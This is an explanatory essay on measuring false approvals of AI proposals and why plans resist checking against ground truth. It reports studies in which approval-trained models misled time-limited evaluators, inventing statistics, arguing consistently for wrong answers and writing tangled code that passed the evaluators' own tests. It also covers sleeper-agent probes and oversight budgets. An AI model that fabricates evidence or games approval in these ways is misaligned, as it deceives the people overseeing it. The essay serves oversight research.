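# Why approval of plans is harder to check against the truth than approval of answers

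## What it means to check an approval

A person or another AI model often has to approve an AI system's proposal before anyone acts on it. Checking an approval means finding out whether the proposal deserved it. This is usually much easier for answers than for plans, and the difference matters more as developers train AI systems to produce proposals that win approval.

Suppose a reviewer has five minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a 5,000-word story. She cannot finish the story in that time, but the answer sounds right, so she approves it. Anyone who has the answer key or has read the whole story can tell if she was wrong. If she then approves a model's plan for a year of research, that decision is harder to check. Somebody would have to spend the year carrying out the plan, and even a bad year would not prove her wrong, because the laboratory's other project might have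 gone worse. If she had rejected the plan, there would be no results to examine.

Published experiments show the difference between checking approval of answers and checking approval of plans. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes per question on stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed three minutes and scored their evaluators against an answer key settled by three to five readers who had no time limit. For research plans, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, write that the ideal evaluation would be to carry out the plan and observe the results, but they call this infeasible for open-ended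 questions that no simulator covers. They instead asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare pairs of plans for 100 research goals, and nobody carried out the plans.

### The basic terms

The *evaluator* is the person or model that approves or rejects a proposal. *Ground truth* is a record of whether the proposal was right or good, and it must come from a source other than the evaluator's verdict. Giving the woman another five minutes with the same answer would not produce ground truth, because whatever fooled her the first time could easily fool her again.

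Every study of evaluators has to treat some verdict as correct. That verdict is the *reference label*, and it may come from an answer key, an outcome or an expert. The term is deliberately weaker than "ground truth". QuALITY's answer key is a vote among readers, but they had the whole text in front of them, so few people would object to calling the result ground truth. The expert preferences that Goel and colleagues collected are also reference labels, but they are much further from ground truth because the experts were predicting how the plans would turn out.

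### Two results, of which one happens

A plan is *sound* if carrying it out would do better on average than a stated alternative, and *unsound* if it would not. Statisticians usually write such comparisons in terms of *potential outcomes*, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. Y(1) is the result if the laboratory carries out the plan, and Y(0) is the result if it takes the alternative. The effect of the plan is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the laboratory can take only one of the two options and the result of the other never occurs.

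Suppose the laboratory carries out the plan and ends the year with four useful findings. Its staff may be pleased, but if continuing their existing project would have produced six, the plan left them two findings short, and they couldn't see that loss in their records. If the alternative was an idle year with no findings, the same plan gained them four. Whether a plan is sound therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with, and a study that leaves the alternative unstated has not defined what it is measuring.

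The words "on average" are needed because a sound plan can fail when an instrument happens to break, and an unsound one can lead to a discovery by luck. In symbols, a plan is sound when E[Y(1) − Y(0)] > 0, where E is the average over all the ways circumstances could turn out.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *PaperGym*, which describes a method for training models to write research plans, that such a plan "admits no verifiable answer". They are right that it can't be verified, because no one is in a position to record whether the plan would beat the stated alternative on average. But there is usually a fact about whether it would, so it makes sense to ask how often an evaluator approves unsound plans, even where no one can count the cases.

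### A thousand plans with nothing hidden

An observer who knew both potential outcomes of every plan could make such a count. For example, an evaluator might read 1,000 plans, 600 of them sound and 400 unsound, and approve 500.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Rejected | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The *false approval rate* is the share of unsound plans that the evaluator approves, here 100 out of 400, or 25%. For answers, it is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. The *failure share of approvals* is the share of approved plans that are unsound, here 100 out of 500, or 20%. People probably confuse the two because both fractions have the same numerator, the 100 unsound plans that the evaluator approved.

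Someone choosing between two evaluators wants the false approval rate, which is the share of bad plans an evaluator approves. Someone about to put money into an approved plan wants the failure share, which is the risk that the plan is bad. The failure share depends heavily on the mix of plans the evaluator receives. Suppose the same evaluator, who approves two thirds of sound plans and a quarter of unsound ones, receives a worse pile of 300 sound plans and 700 unsound ones. She approves 200 sound plans and 175 unsound ones. Her false approval rate is still 25%, but the failure share rises from 20% to about 47%.

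The general relation is

failure share = (u × f) / (u × f + s × t),

where u and s are the shares of unsound and sound plans in the pile, f is the false approval rate, and t is the share of sound plans that the evaluator approves. For the table, this gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. An evaluator who waves everything through shows how misleading the failure share can be as a measure of skill. On the original pile her failure share would be 40%, which sounds merely poor, and her false approval rate would be 100%.

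No real institution could fill in this table, because it sees one result for each of the 500 approved plans and none for the others.

### Proposals built to win approval

The 25% in the table is the rate for one evaluator judging one set of unsound plans. If the bad plans looked better, the rate would go up even though the evaluator had not changed. *Optimisation for approval*, which means training or selecting a system's proposals by how often evaluators approve them, can make bad plans look better in this way. Wen and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect for answers, where false approvals became more frequent after such training.

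Developers already train models on plans in a similar way. Goel and colleagues had a frozen copy of their starting model grade each new research plan against a checklist, and the reward rose with the share of items the plan satisfied. The reward never depended on the result of carrying out a proposed plan. Hindsight influenced it only indirectly, because another model had written the checklists from published papers on completed research.

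This kind of training can enlarge the *approval error*, the difference between how good a proposal looks to the evaluator and how good it is. When the evaluator's score tracks the true value closely enough, an agent that maximises the score also maximises the value. Otherwise it may not. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a web article on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku and shows its overseer only some of the squares. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that fit a complete solution, but cannot tell whether this one does. Being cleverer than the agent does not help much, since most solutions the overseer finds will disagree with the squares it was shown. The Sudoku agent can fix this by showing the whole grid. The author of a research plan cannot do the same, because the year of work that the plan describes has not happened yet.

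### Sandwiching

If a model knows more than the people who supervise it, how can they find out whether their supervision works? In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to study this with models that still know less than some people. Researchers "sandwich" the model between a group that is less capable than it at a task and a group that is more capable, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the other group's judgements. Her examples were people who cannot code supervising a coding model, people who know little economics or physics supervising long answers in those fields, and people fluent in only one language supervising translation between English and French.

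Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design, the *sandwiching study*, with three roles. The non-experts understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge it requires, and they try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. The model has most of the needed knowledge but does not reliably apply it the way they want. The experts, who know enough to judge the result, take no part until the non-experts are satisfied, and then assess how well they did. The aim is to find methods that non-experts could one day use correctly on the first attempt, without an expert to check the result.

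For their own trial, the researchers took a shortcut by using multiple-choice questions, so that an existing answer key could replace the experts. On the timed QuALITY questions, people working alone got 49% right, the model alone got between 59% and 67% depending on the prompt, and people who could chat with the model got 77%. The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four participants. The researchers excluded a fifth participant, who had scored 89% without help, because sandwiching requires participants the model can help, and it had little to offer such a fast reader.

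With the model's help, the participants' average confidence on QuALITY rose from 38% to 75%. That rise alone is equally consistent with the model informing people and with it persuading them whether or not it was right. Distinguishing the two required the answer key, which showed that the model had mostly informed people. But where the participants' pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 12% of the answers were still wrong. If a second non-expert had marked the answers under the same time limit, a false claim that persuaded the participants could have persuaded the marker too, and the shared error would have counted as a success. A sandwiching study therefore needs a reference better than the non-expert.

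In Cotra's examples, the reference is an expert who can see the fault in the text itself, as when someone fluent in both languages spots a mistranslation. An experienced researcher reading a year-long plan will also spot faults that a novice misses, but she hasn't seen how the year turns out either. Her verdict, like the novice's, is a *foresight rating*, a judgement given before the consequences are known. A *hindsight rating* comes from someone who has seen the consequences, or a simulation of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing non-experts on tasks that experts find easy to judge, with the expert's evaluation as ground truth. That works as long as experts do find the task easy, which is in doubt for a novel year-long plan.

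Recent studies mostly avoid the difficulty through their choice of task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) builds on the sandwiching experiments and tests whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) came closer to plans in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, where non-experts, most of them simulated by a language model, steered a system that wrote requirements for a website. The researchers had derived the "true" requirements from existing websites beforehand, so they could score how many of them the finished document met. That score is a sensible measure of whether the user got what she wanted, but it doesn't measure whether building the website was a good idea.

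### A difference of degree

Whether something can be checked depends on more than whether it is an answer or a plan. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Answers fall at both ends. A forecast has no ground truth until the date arrives, and a disputed scientific claim may have none for decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an aether, so an evaluator who approved that false answer in 1880 would have matched the expert reference labels.

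Some plans are very easy to check. Cotra points out that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but its training never had to depend on their judgement because each game ends in a win or a loss. A plan to move a button on a web page is similarly easy to check. The site's owner can show the new layout to a random half of the visitors for a week, compare the two halves and put the button back. The plan is short, so the result comes soon, and it is reversible, so it is worth trying even if the owner doubts it will work. Because the owner can repeat it over thousands of visitors, they can also estimate the average of both potential outcomes, which they could not do from a single visitor.

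A year-long research plan usually has none of these advantages, which creates three difficulties. The first is *counterfactual comparison*: the plan's worth depends on what the alternative would have produced, and the laboratory cannot spend the same year on both. The second is *delay*, since the consequences may arrive long after the evaluator has approved a hundred more plans, or after developers have trained a model on her approvals. The third is *rejection*, because a rejected plan is not carried out and its outcome is never recorded. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*: an earlier decision determines which cases have recorded outcomes. In the table above, 300 of the 400 unsound plans are in the rejected row. Even an institution that judged every approved plan perfectly would find only the other 100. It could calculate that 20% of approved plans were unsound, but not the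 false approval rate, which requires the total number of unsound plans.

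## How false approvals are measured when the correct answer is known

To measure the false approval rate for answers, researchers choose questions that already have an answer key and collect a model's answers before and after training for approval. Evaluators judge the answers under a time limit, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The researchers then use the key to count how many wrong answers the evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 with models of about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their percentages are specific to those models and evaluators, but the method does not depend on model size.

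### Questions, models and evaluators

For reading comprehension, the researchers used QuALITY. They kept only two of each question's four possible answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. For programming, they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They drew 250 questions from each set.

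The "before" models had learned to imitate existing answers and programs. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This usually means training a reward model to predict people's ratings, then training the original model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. For QuALITY they tried two rewards. The task-specific reward came from people's judgements of answers with supporting arguments, and the general reward came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one.

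The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for APPS, so they looked at how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's.

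Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. They worked for about 150 hours in total, earned more for correct verdicts and never saw the same question twice. Each verdict was a confidence between 0 and 100% that the answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The researchers had started with 45 freelancers and 20 students and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including people who agreed with whatever the model argued. An unscreened group would probably have approved more wrong answers.

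The researchers computed the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This prevents the rate from rising just because training corrected the obvious mistakes. Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers, 40 with obvious mistakes and 60 with subtle ones. An evaluator approves 10 of the obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones, so her false approval rate is 40%. If training corrects all 40 obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, her rate rises to 30 out of 60, or 50%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. QuALITY questions also have only two options, so a model that is wrong both times has picked the same wrong option. Apart from chance differences between evaluators, any change in approval must then come from the argument.

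### More approval without more correct answers

| Task and reward | False approval rate before | After | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The abstract gives the first of these rises as "24.1%", which means percentage points. In relative terms the rate went up by 59%.

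Evaluators' overall approval rate also rose, by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who saw only the evaluators' verdicts would have concluded that the models had improved. With the task-specific reward, the share of QuALITY answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

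Evaluators put as much effort into checking the model's work after it was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The rise in errors was also widespread, affecting 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three comparisons. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of approval and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models gave more correct answers, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the reward, rather than extra training itself, was the main cause.

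### How wrong answers persuaded people

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it defended one answer throughout. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones seemed to support the argument. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

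Training changed the programs in a similar way. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

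The programming result is less surprising given that the researchers rewarded programs for passing easy tests. APPS also counts a program as wrong whether it fails one test or all of them, so some of the trained model's programs may have fooled people because they were closer to correct. The QuALITY result with the general reward is better evidence about ordinary training, because developers do use preferences like those from Chatbot Arena and nobody designed that reward around the evaluators' weaknesses.

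In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating after RLHF, well above the baseline. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more frequent. This supports the general concern but doesn't provide another false approval rate, because it measures misleading language rather than how often people approved wrong answers.

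Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a probe could detect flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their probe scored 99.3% on AuROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model, even after Wen and colleagues made the probe more flexible and searched for the best settings.

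The probe's success at detecting planted deception poorly predicted its success at detecting errors produced by ordinary training. The researchers could discover this only because they knew the correct answers in both cases. A sleeper agent may be unusually easy to detect because its trigger gives the probe something definite to find, while an approval-trained model may hold no internal sign that a program is wrong.

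### More time and more help

People can become more confident in a wrong answer even when they have much longer to check than the three minutes allowed for the 5,000-word story. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. After their research they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, including in the group who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

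The researchers suggest that people found support for one of the AI's claims and took it as support for the conclusion. That is plausible, but the questions might mislead anyone who searches the web, even without an AI answer. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer got 73% right, about the same as the two main groups (73% and 74%). This comparison is weak because the group was small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

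Accuracy figures like these can hide a very high false approval rate. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a model before answering and got 71% of the questions right, while the model alone got 75%. Someone who accepted every model answer without reading it would have scored 75%, with a false approval rate of 100%. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did no better overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which are the only ones that count towards the false approval rate.

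The same concern applies to some of the good results from the first sandwiching study. Besides QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues tested people on MMLU, a set of factual questions from many subjects. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations, they found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy requires no ability to recognise a bad answer, and it becomes less useful as models become able to answer everything their evaluators can. It does not explain the gains on QuALITY, where the answers are in a story rather than in general knowledge.

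AI can also help with the checking, but the kind of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's AI model, each with a reference label from high-quality human raters. Ordinary raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The researchers then took the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and showed different groups of raters different parts of its work.

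Raters who saw the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning were less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were more accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the verdict with the reasoning and a confidence score lowered their accuracy. A false approval rate therefore applies only to a particular evaluator with a particular kind of help, and researchers have to measure it again when either changes.

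### Confident approval of faulty code

Coding agents, which write and edit programs with little supervision, give people larger pieces of work to approve. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with such an agent. The researchers planted a defect in the agent's code in two of the six tasks, so they knew exactly what each participant needed to find. The automatic checks did not catch these defects, and the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

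Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants fixed the defect in 28 and handed in faulty code in 43, which gives a false approval rate of 61%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident on average, so confidence ratings would have done little to identify the bad approvals.

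Most participants did try to check the code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The 43 failures occurred at different points in this process:

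| What the participant did | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The last four are failures of repair more than of judgement. Without them, participants overlooked the defect in 39 of 71 tasks, or 55%.

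Both figures depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Feedback and/or practice may have helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

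### What the method needs

Wen and colleagues could measure false approvals because they had four things. A year-long research plan provides none of them in the same form.

- A cheap answer key. A computer can run a program through all its tests in very little time, and the QuALITY answers came with the dataset. Each label for a research plan would cost a year of work.
- Labels for approved and rejected items alike. Suppose an evaluator approves 41 wrong answers before training and 65 after it. If the key covered only approved answers, nobody could tell whether the wrong answers had become more convincing or the model was just producing more of them. The full key shows whether there were 100 wrong answers both times. A laboratory that carries out only the plans it approves has no such total.
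- Immediate results. The researchers could score a trial round, drop the weak evaluators and pay the others for correct verdicts. With year-long plans, the trial round alone would take a year.
- One correct verdict per item. The chosen answer to a QuALITY question is right or wrong regardless of what else the model could have written. Whether a plan is sound depends on the alternative, and a single result cannot settle it.

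## Deciding whether a plan that was carried out was a good one

When the year is over, the laboratory knows what its plan produced but still has to decide whether the plan was sound. The results don't show what the alternative would have produced. They also depend on luck and on the people who did the work, and they cover only the effects that somebody measured.

### Compared with what

The laboratory can see what its plan produced but not what the alternative would have produced. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. In his example, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so nobody can know what the pupil would have scored under the standard one.

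He described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that usually can't be tested. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch off and on will feel sure of its effect, because little else in the room changes between flicks. But if a laboratory tries the alternative plan next year, some of its staff will have left, the others will have learned from the first year, and its competitors will have published new results.

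The other way is to estimate an average over many cases, as a website's owner can do by showing a new layout to half of the visitors. For a year-long research plan, the control group would have to be other laboratories that could have followed the plan but took the alternative. Suppose a lottery assigns 20 of 40 similar laboratories to the plan and the other 20 to their existing projects. The result would be an estimate for laboratories of that kind, and applying it to one of them would require assuming that it resembles the others. Many plans, such as a merger of two particular departments, have no group of similar cases.

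*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both situations. In a six-year randomised trial, Georgia State University tested a data-driven way of advising students, and graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points. The university could run the trial because it had many students to divide between the new advising and the control.

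After New Jersey introduced an algorithm to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial, the number of people in pretrial detention fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from the wider reforms that often accompany them. The size of the algorithm's effect also depends on whether it is compared with the old system or with the same reforms and no algorithm. New Jersey has only one court system, so there is no second one without the algorithm to compare it with, and the 67% drop measures neither effect unless everything else would have stayed the same.

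### How much one result shows

Suppose we have settled which alternative to compare a plan with, and the plan either meets its target or fails. Sound plans succeed 80% of the time, unsound ones 50%, and the alternative 65%. Before the work starts, a plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

Out of 200 such plans, 100 are sound and 100 unsound. The sound plans produce 80 successes and the unsound ones 50, so a plan that succeeded has an 80 in 130 chance of being sound, or 62%. Of the 70 plans that fail, 20 are sound, so a plan that failed still has a 29% chance of being sound. After a year of work, the estimate has moved from 50% to either 62% or 29%.

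Repeating the plan shows only slowly whether it is sound. Each success multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Three successes in a row raise the chance from 50% to 80%, but it takes seven to pass 95%, which would take a single laboratory seven years. One success followed by one failure would lower the chance to 39%. These figures assume that luck in one attempt doesn't affect the next.

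If the same failure rates hold for the 500 approved plans in the opening section's table, of which 400 were sound and 100 unsound, then on average 80 of the sound plans and 50 of the unsound ones would fail. An institution that labelled every failed plan unsound would conclude that 26% of the approved plans were unsound, when the true figure is 20%. The overall error is only six percentage points, but 80 of the 130 plans labelled unsound would be sound, and half of the unsound plans would be labelled sound.

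If the institution knew the two success rates, it could work back from the 130 failures to the correct 20%, but it still couldn't tell which plans were unsound. For novel research plans, nobody knows those rates.

### Judging decisions by their results

People often infer much more from a single result than this arithmetic justifies. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new from his death about whether the physician had chosen well. Seven of the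 eight students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

This *outcome bias* also appeared in a much larger replication. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so some of the gap may reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. Among the 44 who thought it should not count, a smaller gap remained (1.71 against 0.96). The replication used only one scenario, so its figures may not carry over to other kinds of decision.

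It is often reasonable to consider results when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, or when it can improve the estimates of the odds used in similar decisions later. A laboratory that raises its estimate from 50% to 62% after a success is reasoning correctly, but it would show outcome bias if it treated the success as proof.

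Showing people what the alternative would have produced doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, and participants learned how the gamble would have turned out. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The gamble's outcome affected their ratings even though they knew both results, whereas a laboratory that carries out one plan doesn't see what the alternative would have produced.

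Professionals make the same mistake even when they have good reason to be accurate. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared football shots that went in off the goalpost with shots from similar positions that hit the post and stayed out. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, and the scorers had played no better on average than the players who missed, according to UTS (2019), the university where Page worked. Managers still gave the scorers more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them more highly.

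Advice from an AI model may reduce the bias. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team asked British and American adults to imagine driving a taxi to the airport. One route made drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%. All participants read that they had taken the better route, and half read that their passenger had missed the flight. Without AI advice, the share who chose the worse route for the next trip was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a smooth journey. When participants saw AI advice by default, the difference was 10 points. However, 94% of participants without advice finished the experiment, compared with 70% of those shown it, so some of the improvement may be due to differences in who finished.

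A chance result can also affect an AI model's later decisions. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a log of at least 180 past runs for each of two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. Each model wrote a lesson from a single run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool, given both the log and the lesson. When the lesson came from a chance failure of the better tool, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

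Nakayashiki found no comparable effect after a lucky success of the worse tool, and only six of the models clearly showed the effect after a failure. The effect was also much stronger when the log did not include a statement that failures were independent, and in those cases switching tools may have been a sensible precaution against a continuing fault. The finding still matters for using models to label finished plans, because these models had far better evidence than a single outcome and some of them gave it too little weight.

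### The people who carry out the plan

A research plan may call for a dataset that turns out to be full of errors. If a technician notices and replaces it, the project may still produce several good findings, and the laboratory may credit the plan with a success that was partly hers. A less careful team could have followed the same plan and found nothing.

Even a well-designed comparison can reveal little about whether a plan was good if people don't follow the plan. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could use it, but those caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. The pilot was a fair test of giving caseworkers the tool, but it could show very little about whether following the recommendations would have helped anyone.

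Baron and Hershey tried to separate the decision from its execution in their fourth experiment. They told participants that the physician who chose an operation never performed it, had no control over who did, and knew nothing that the participants did not. Participants still rated the decisions higher when the outcomes were good, by an average of about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning plans to teams at random, as one experiment with research ideas did, so that the best teams do not all end up with the same kind of plan. But a plan may be good for one team and bad for another. Suppose a careful team would produce five findings from it on average and a hurried team two, while either would produce three from an alternative plan. The first plan is then the better choice only for the careful team, so judging it requires knowing who will carry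 it out.

### Harms that nobody recorded

A plan may clearly succeed on the chosen measure even though the measure leaves out something important. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Liu and colleagues report that, in a test by outside researchers, the tool produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients and missed 67% of those who had sepsis. A hospital that counted only the patients treated after a correct alert would record more and more successes, but would leave out the patients the tool missed and any harm done when staff grew tired of false alarms and stopped responding.

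The New Jersey figure has a similar gap. Pretrial risk assessment is meant to predict whether defendants will miss court or commit new crimes, and a fall in detention does not show how often either happened. A complete comparison would count both, along with the benefit to people who stayed out of jail.

How long a plan's effects are measured also matters, because some take years to appear. A laboratory could meet its targets for the year by putting off equipment maintenance, and nobody would attribute the later cost to the plan. Measuring for too short a time can also make a plan look worse than it was, for instance when a project with few findings trains a student who later makes an important discovery.

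### Whether more time to read would help

An evaluator might avoid all this by studying the plan closely enough before approving it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes a related case in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks limited human effort is a more central problem for oversight than the one people often describe, which is that some AI actions are too subtle for any human to understand. In his view, humans would eventually understand almost any particular action if they spent long enough on it, but AI systems will take too many actions for that. A developer therefore has to decide how much human effort to spend per action, and better oversight methods produce more accurate judgements with the same effort.

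This describes code review well, an example raised in the comments on the post. A reviewer can read the new code, the tests and the steps the AI took. Any security flaw is in the code, so a reviewer who misses it in ten minutes may find it in ten hours. Many faults in plans can be found the same way. With enough time, a careful reader will notice that the budget doesn't add up, that the schedule needs the same machine in two places at once, or that an experiment has no control condition.

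Suppose a plan depends entirely on whether a new compound stays stable at room temperature. Nobody has tested this, and the best existing evidence puts the chance at 50%. An evaluator with ten minutes might guess 80%, and more reading could correct her estimate to 50%, which is a useful improvement. Further reading would not tell her whether the compound is stable, but an afternoon of laboratory tests might.

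Shlegeris could reply that the afternoon is also a cost, which an evaluator with a larger budget could pay. That is right for facts that a small test can reveal, but the evaluator is then running part of the plan rather than reading it. Other facts emerge only after months of work that depend on earlier results. Shlegeris distinguishes oversight that produces too few labels for the money from oversight that produces them too late. A bigger budget can pay for more reviewers, but it cannot always deliver the results of a project's ninth month any sooner, and it cannot supply the missing comparison with the alternative.

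### A working definition

The idea of a sound plan is still useful despite these difficulties, but a label needs more detail than "it worked". A study of approvals can define a plan as sound if its expected result over a specified period, counting specified harms, is better than that of a specified alternative. The descriptions of both the plan and the alternative should include the team carrying them out.

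The expected result depends on the facts when the work began, including those nobody yet knew. If the compound was always unstable, the plan was unsound, even though an evaluator who put the chance at 50% had reasoned well. Her approval still counts towards the false approval rate, whether or not she could have known about the instability.

The details can change the label. Suppose a research plan would start slowly but do better later, and would use up tissue samples that a neighbouring team needs. The expected numbers of findings might be as follows.

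| What the comparison covers | Plan | Existing project | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in one year | 4 | 5 | Unsound |
| Findings in three years | 12 | 9 | Sound |
| Findings in three years, minus 4 that the neighbouring team loses | 8 | 9 | Unsound |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but each row addresses a different question, so an evaluator who approved the plan would be right in one and wrong in two. The researchers therefore need to choose the alternative, the period and the harms, and tell the evaluator what they chose, before she gives her verdict. If they choose after seeing the results, they can make almost any approval look right.

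## Waiting for the consequences

Researchers who judge a plan by its results over a year have to wait a year for those results. In the meantime, the developer may replace the AI model that wrote the plan, the evaluator may change how she works, and the field may advance. The results still describe the old plan correctly, but they are a poorer guide to the evaluator's current approvals.

### Labels for a model nobody uses

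Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and a laboratory spends a year carrying out the first model's plans, starting when that model is released. By the time the laboratory finishes, the fifth model is writing new plans, and the laboratory has results only for a model four generations older.

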